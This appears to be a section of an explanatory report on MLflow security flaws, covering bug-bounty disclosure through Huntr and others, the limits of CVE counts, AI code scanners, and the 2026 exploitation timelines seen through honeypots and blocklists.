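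Self-hosting also limits the damage from leaked keys. A lab can put its tracker on a private network, where a key is useless to an outsider who can't connect to the server. But the lab then has to install every security update itself, and an unpatched server may be more dangerous than a hosted service. If a large lab has its own security team, self-hosting is probably the better choice for its most valuable research. A start-up with nobody to maintain a server would probably be safer with a single-tenant service and its own storage bucket.

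## How flaws are found, disclosed and attacked

An organisation that hosts its own tracker has to install each security update before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes. The time available depends on who finds the flaw, whom they tell and when the details become public. Researchers reported several of MLflow's most serious flaws through Huntr, a programme that until mid-2026 paid for reports of flaws in open-source AI software.

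### How Huntr handled a report

Adam Nygate founded Huntr in 2020. Protect AI, whose researchers found the first serious MLflow flaw, bought Huntr and relaunched it in August 2023 as a programme devoted to AI. According to Protect AI, Huntr was the world's fifth-largest issuer of CVE numbers in 2022. CyberMaterial reports that Huntr's first AI contest offered $50,000 for flaws in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models.

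Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* describe how a report moved through the programme:

1. A researcher sent Huntr a private report with a working demonstration of the flaw.
2. Huntr invited the software's maintainers to confirm or reject it. If they didn't reply, Huntr decided within 45 days.
3. If the report was valid, Huntr paid the researcher and, where appropriate, issued a CVE.
4. The maintainers repaired the flaw, and Huntr paid whoever wrote the fix.
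5. Huntr published the report and any CVE 90 days after the researcher filed it, unless the maintainers asked for longer.

Huntr paid the most for flaws that directly affected AI systems. It might multiply the bounty by up to ten if a flaw let someone read or write models or training data. Path traversal flaws in a tracking server usually allow this, so MLflow was an attractive target for bounty hunters.

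Other kinds of flaw rarely earned anything. Huntr normally classed a report as informational if it was about a local library that loads pickles, a login page that allows unlimited guesses, or a request-forgery flaw that hides the reply from the attacker. Most of the ten MLflow CVEs that HiddenLayer issued in 2024 would probably have been classed as informational under the first rule. These rules also covered flaws in the systems that test a project's code, where auditors found two of Kubeflow's three critical problems.

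Huntr generally didn't issue a CVE if a project's maintainers didn't want one, although it could overrule them if a flaw seriously endangered many users. Whether a flaw got a CVE therefore depended partly on where the researcher reported it.

### Huntr's owners and the end of its open-source programme

Protect AI sold security products for machine learning, so it stood to gain if companies worried about flaws in their AI software. It also owned a programme that found such flaws and issued CVEs for them. Maintainers could reject reports, which gave some protection against exaggeration. But the programme didn't accept reports about Protect AI's own products, which had a separate disclosure policy.

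Palo Alto Networks acquired Huntr in July 2025. The company's Adam Nygate says Huntr has been among the ten largest contributors to the US National Vulnerability Database every year since 2022. One company's decisions about what to reward could therefore noticeably affect the public record of vulnerabilities.

Huntr stopped accepting reports about open-source software on 30 June 2026 and froze the remaining ones on 31 July. Researchers now compete to attack AI agents in environments that Huntr controls. Only its programme for malicious model files continues in the old form. Huntr said a major reason was to spare maintainers the work of assessing reports.

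Reports that Huntr hadn't finished processing by the deadline stay private. This protects projects that haven't yet fixed a flaw, but it doesn't help if the maintainers never read the report. The researcher still knows about the flaw, no longer has a bounty to wait for, and must start the disclosure process again elsewhere.

The closure may also make the history of these flaws harder to check. Many CVE records link to a Huntr report as their main evidence, and Huntr doesn't guarantee that researchers and maintainers can reach their old reports after October 2026.

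### The Zero Day Initiative and GitHub

The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend, covers software of every kind and works more slowly than Huntr. It published CVE-2026-2033, a path traversal flaw in MLflow, 197 days after a researcher reported it, more than twice Huntr's usual 90 days. It published another MLflow flaw, a default administrator password, after about four months. Exploit Intel lists the initiative's own number for the password flaw, ZDI-CAN-28256, along with working exploit code.

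A longer wait gives maintainers more time to write a fix but leaves users unwarned for longer. The initiative also seems to depend less on the maintainers' agreement. MLflow's maintainers later argued that the default password wasn't a remote vulnerability, the kind of objection that would usually have prevented a CVE at Huntr.

Huntr advised maintainers to move to GitHub's security advisories. A researcher sends a private report through the project's GitHub page, the maintainers write the advisory, and GitHub can issue the CVE. MLflow used this process for CVE-2026-64849, the webhook flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026.

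A privately reported flaw can still become public if someone else finds and publishes it. According to the copy of the advisory in Endor Labs' *MLflow*, the user freeman-bb reported the webhook flaw privately on 12 June. Two weeks later another user, AUTHENSOR, found it by reading the code and described it in a public bug report. Anyone following MLflow's bug reports could have learned about it five weeks before a fixed version came out.

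### What a CVE count measures

In 2024, JFrog counted 38 high and critical CVEs in MLflow over two years, and far fewer in Jenkins, an older tool that automates building and testing software. JFrog said this was to be expected because open-source MLOps platforms were all fairly new, the oldest being about five years old, and AI experts usually aren't security experts. It thought the CVE figures easily confirmed this view.

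Both reasons are plausible, but the figures only weakly support them, because MLflow's total would also be high if researchers had searched it harder. During roughly the second of JFrog's two years, Huntr paid for flaws in AI software, with the largest rewards for reaching models and data. It would presumably have paid nothing for a flaw in Jenkins, which isn't AI software.

A bounty also rewards researchers for returning to the same code. Whenever MLflow's maintainers fixed a path check, a researcher who bypassed the fix could file a new report and earn another CVE. These repeated reports eventually made MLflow safer, but they also raised its CVE count.

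HiddenLayer's ten CVEs, all scored 8.8, came out two months before JFrog's article. If JFrog included them, they make up more than a quarter of the 38. Most of them concern loading a pickle, which JFrog calls an inherent flaw and says doesn't get a CVE. JFrog also doesn't say whether its figure for Jenkins includes plugins, the optional add-ons that supply many of its features.

A fairer test of code quality would give one team the same time with each program. Nobody seems to have done this for MLflow and Jenkins. JFrog's study of six MLOps platforms came closer, but JFrog didn't publish how long its researchers spent on each.

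The flaws themselves are better evidence of the quality of MLflow's design than their number, which bounties can raise by encouraging more people to look. MLflow's developers fixed CVE-2023-1177 and three years later had to fix CVE-2026-2614, which let attackers read files in almost the same way. They also added whole groups of endpoints that the login didn't protect. These are signs of weak design, but they don't show that MLflow is worse than its competitors, because a tracker that few researchers have studied may contain the same mistakes.

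Reports of flaws have continued since Huntr's bounties ended. MLflow 3.17.0, released in October 2026, cites at least 13 security advisories, although researchers may have reported some of those flaws before the programme closed.

### AI scanners and Cycode's 38 findings

Companies have long used programs that search source code for flaws. Most follow rules, such as looking for places where text from a web request reaches a function that opens files. The main drawback of these scanners, according to *SastBench* (Feiglin and Dar, 2026), is that they also flag a lot of harmless code. A person then has to examine every alert.

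In *Introducing Agentic Code Scanning*, the security company Cycode describes running its scanners on an old version of MLflow that contained a known file-read flaw. One rule produced 573 alerts, of which two were in the right file. Cycode's new scanner, which uses a language model to decide where to look and then tries to disprove each finding, returned a single confirmed explanation of the flaw.

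*Cycode's AI Scanner Found 38 Bugs in MLflow* (Smith, 2026) gives a fuller account of the scanner's findings from Ronen Slavin, Cycode's chief technology officer. The scanner identified 87 possible flaws in MLflow and kept 38 after removing duplicates and tracing each one to its cause. They included unsafe handling of links in the artifact store and of file names in archives, as well as a template injection, in which a server treats a user's text as instructions for building a page.

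The total happens to match JFrog's, but these are not 38 new CVEs. Cycode deliberately chose an old version of MLflow, so its developers may since have fixed many of the flaws. Cycode also judged for itself which findings were real.

Cycode tested an AI scanner on six programs with known CVEs, including MLflow. The scanner found all six flaws, while Cycode's own rules found three and two widely used scanners, Semgrep and CodeQL, found none. Cycode had developed the AI scanner on these six programs, so the scanner should have done well on them. Cycode kept four other, deliberately vulnerable programs for a separate check. Slavin called the published result "an existence proof, not a rate", because it came from a single run.

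A language model might also have read about the CVEs during its training. Slavin replies that the scanner was never told which flaw to find, and that in Jellyfin, a media server, it followed a user's input through six function calls from a different starting point than the public advisory's. This is fairly good evidence against simple recall, but the model may still have learned which parts of a well-known program were suspicious.

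Only the AI scanner found the two flaws caused by a missing permission check. A rule can recognise a dangerous line of code, but it can't recognise that a check is missing. This result is the most relevant one for MLflow because several of its 2026 flaws were of the same type, including the job endpoints that didn't require a login and the upload endpoint that let users overwrite each other's models.

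Attackers can use such tools too. Cycode got its results with an inexpensive model whose weights anyone can download. It also points out that an attacker needs to find only one usable flaw, while defenders must keep searching all of their code.

Skilled people still have to check what AI tools find. After using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its own code for more than 30 days, Tenable concluded that the model made one senior researcher as productive as five. It warned that without that researcher, a company would quickly get findings that nobody could use. Contrast Security tested three AI scanners and found that they all agreed on only 5% of findings. When only one scanner reports a flaw, someone has to check whether it is real or a mistake.

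Maintainers do much of this work. AI tools that can write many plausible reports would clearly add to the burden Huntr described when it explained its closure, although Huntr didn't mention AI. Careful reports can also be delayed, as Gopinath's was until he emailed Databricks.

Several people now find the same MLflow flaws at about the same time. Two people reported the webhook flaw within two weeks, and others then separately reported ways to bypass the fix. An attacker could presumably have found the flaw and the bypasses just as quickly, so keeping a flaw secret for months probably protects users less than it used to.

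### From patch to attack in two MLflow flaws

The histories of two 2026 flaws show how much the time operators have to respond can vary. CVE-2026-2652 let people use some MLflow endpoints without logging in, even when the server's login was turned on. CVE-2026-64849 let people make the server fetch internal addresses, including the one that supplies its cloud credentials.

| Event | CVE-2026-2652 | CVE-2026-64849 |
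|---|---|---|
| Private report | Probably about 14 February | 12 June |
| First public description | 15 May | 26 June |
| Fix in MLflow's code | 18 February | By 31 July |
| Release of the fixed version | 20 or 23 February | 31 July |
| Publication of the CVE | 15 May | 17 August |
| First attack that researchers saw | 20 July | Within hours of the CVE |

CrowdSec dates version 3.10.0, which fixed the login flaw, to 20 February, while MLflow's release list gives 23 February. The CVE followed on 15 May. Huntr handled the report, and its 90-day rule probably explains the delay. If so, the flaw was reported 90 days earlier, on 14 February, and the maintainers fixed it within four days.

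Users gained little from this speed unless they happened to upgrade. In its list of releases, MLflow advertises 3.10.0 for its workspaces and improved web pages. But the code change was publicly titled "Add missing authentication for FastAPI routes", so any attacker who read the title could learn where to look. Similarly, CVE-2026-2393, the first of the two 2026 webhook flaws, was probably also fixed in 3.10.0, but OSV dates its publication through Huntr to 11 May.

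CrowdSec first saw an attack on the login flaw 66 days after the CVE was published, but it could have missed earlier ones because it had no rule for detecting them until 24 June.

Operators had much less time with the webhook flaw. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) says the flaw became public on 2 August and received its CVE number on 17 August. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record, shows that GitHub reserved the number on 20 July and published the entry at 21:16 UTC on 17 August. The security firm watchTowr says attacks began within hours of the number's assignment, but it must mean the entry's publication.

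On 19 August, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026) reported the addition the same day. CISA gave US federal agencies until 2 September to act. The catalogue entry, which stack.watch reproduces, also refers them to rules on forensic triage, which means looking for signs that an intruder has already got in.

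The bank has so far relied on a scanner that reports known CVEs. With the webhook flaw, that would have left it only a few hours to respond, at the end of the working day in New York and in the middle of the night in London. Installing every MLflow release within two weeks would have made it safe before the attacks began. Frequent upgrades are worthwhile for a server that strangers can reach, even though a new version can break something, as 3.16.0 did when it blocked ordinary users from some web pages.

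### What honeypots and blocklists can show

A honeypot is a decoy server that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost any request it receives is suspicious. Yordan Ganchev of watchTowr told Cyber Daily that the company's honeypots had recorded attempts to extract credentials and secrets from well-known internal addresses. A honeypot receives the attack itself, including the address the attacker wants MLflow to contact, so these records are good evidence of what the attackers were after, but they can't show whether the same attack worked on real servers.

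CrowdSec's software compares requests to its users' servers with rules for known attacks and reports the source addresses of any matches. CrowdSec adds these addresses to blocklists, which other users can use to refuse connections. In the 17 days from 20 July, it logged 352 signals of attacks on the login flaw from 129 addresses. The average was about 21 signals a day, and the peak was 67 on the last day, although one day isn't enough to establish a trend.

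A signal doesn't show that anyone broke in, because the same request could come from a criminal, a researcher or a company checking its own servers. For example, a public template for Nuclei, a scanning program, tests for the flaw by requesting the server's list of jobs and checking for a response. The number of addresses doesn't give the number of attackers either, since one person can rent many servers. CrowdSec thinks most of the addresses belonged to rented cloud servers, with 27% of them in the Netherlands.

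CrowdSec also linked 79% of the attempts to taking over infrastructure, 17% to preparing for ransomware and 5% to data theft, and concluded that attackers "want the machine, not the models". It doesn't explain how it determined the attempts' purposes. A request for a list of jobs looks the same whatever the sender plans to do next, so CrowdSec may have relied on other activity from the same addresses or on what the flaw makes possible. The 5% figure is therefore weak evidence that attackers have little interest in models.

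CrowdSec's figures are consistent with watchTowr's report of attempts to steal cloud credentials. The two sources cover different flaws, and a thief could use the credentials either to run programs at the victim's expense or to copy every model in the bucket. CrowdSec goes too far in calling exposed servers "trivially taken". The login flaw alone lets an attacker submit jobs, but whether those jobs can do damage depends on the operator's settings.

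The attacks a security company sees depend partly on where its customers are. CrowdSec found the most targets in Germany and France, but it is a French company and may have more users there. It classed 34% of the targeted organisations as small offices, which may reflect who installs its software as much as whom the attackers prefer.

Honeypots and blocklists are best at detecting people who scan large parts of the internet. An intruder who wanted one AI lab's training records could avoid honeypots by connecting only to that lab's server, and avoid blocklists by using an address that had never attacked anyone else.

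### Older attacks, exposed servers and victims

Attackers were interested in MLflow well before 2026. GCVE reproduces honeypot data on CVE-2023-1177 from the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit group that monitors attacks. Its honeypots recorded the first attempt on 14 October 2023, almost seven months after the flaw became public, and were still receiving attempts on 6 September 2026, with 75 connections that day. Some of this traffic may come from automated scanners whose owners never removed an old test. Shadowserver is 70% confident that these are real attempts.

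KEVIntel, a second source in the same entry, lists a successful attack using this flaw, dated July 2025, with 70% confidence and no named victim. CISA has not added the flaw to its catalogue, and its February 2025 assessment mentions only a demonstration. A flaw's absence from CISA's catalogue doesn't mean that operators can safely ignore it.

There seems to be no public, dated count of the MLflow servers exposed to either of the 2026 flaws. CrowdSec implies that there are fairly few but gives no figure. MLflow's download figures don't measure the number of exposed servers, and Robbie Mueller of the security company ArmorCode told Cyber Daily that he would be cautious about estimating exposure from them. If a bank's pipeline installs MLflow in a new container every night, it adds about 30 downloads a month, even if the bank has only one server. Many other users install only the client library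 and never run a server.

A search engine for internet-connected devices, which HiddenLayer used to count ClearML servers, would give a better estimate. It would still miss MLflow servers on private networks, and it might count honeypots as real servers.

No organisation seems to have publicly confirmed that attackers broke in through MLflow. Rescana's *Active Exploitation of MLflow SSRF Vulnerability (CVE-2026-64849) Enables Cloud Credential Theft* describes "several confirmed incidents" in which attackers stole cloud credentials, then installed cryptocurrency miners or created new accounts to keep their access. Rescana, a security vendor, doesn't name the organisations affected or explain how it confirmed the incidents, though thieves could plausibly use stolen credentials in these ways.

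Some victims may not know their credentials were stolen, because the MLflow server can keep working normally afterwards. If the bank had been running a vulnerable version in August, it could check MLflow for webhooks that its staff hadn't created, although a careful attacker would have deleted theirs. The cloud provider's logs would be a better place to look for signs that someone had used the stolen credentials.
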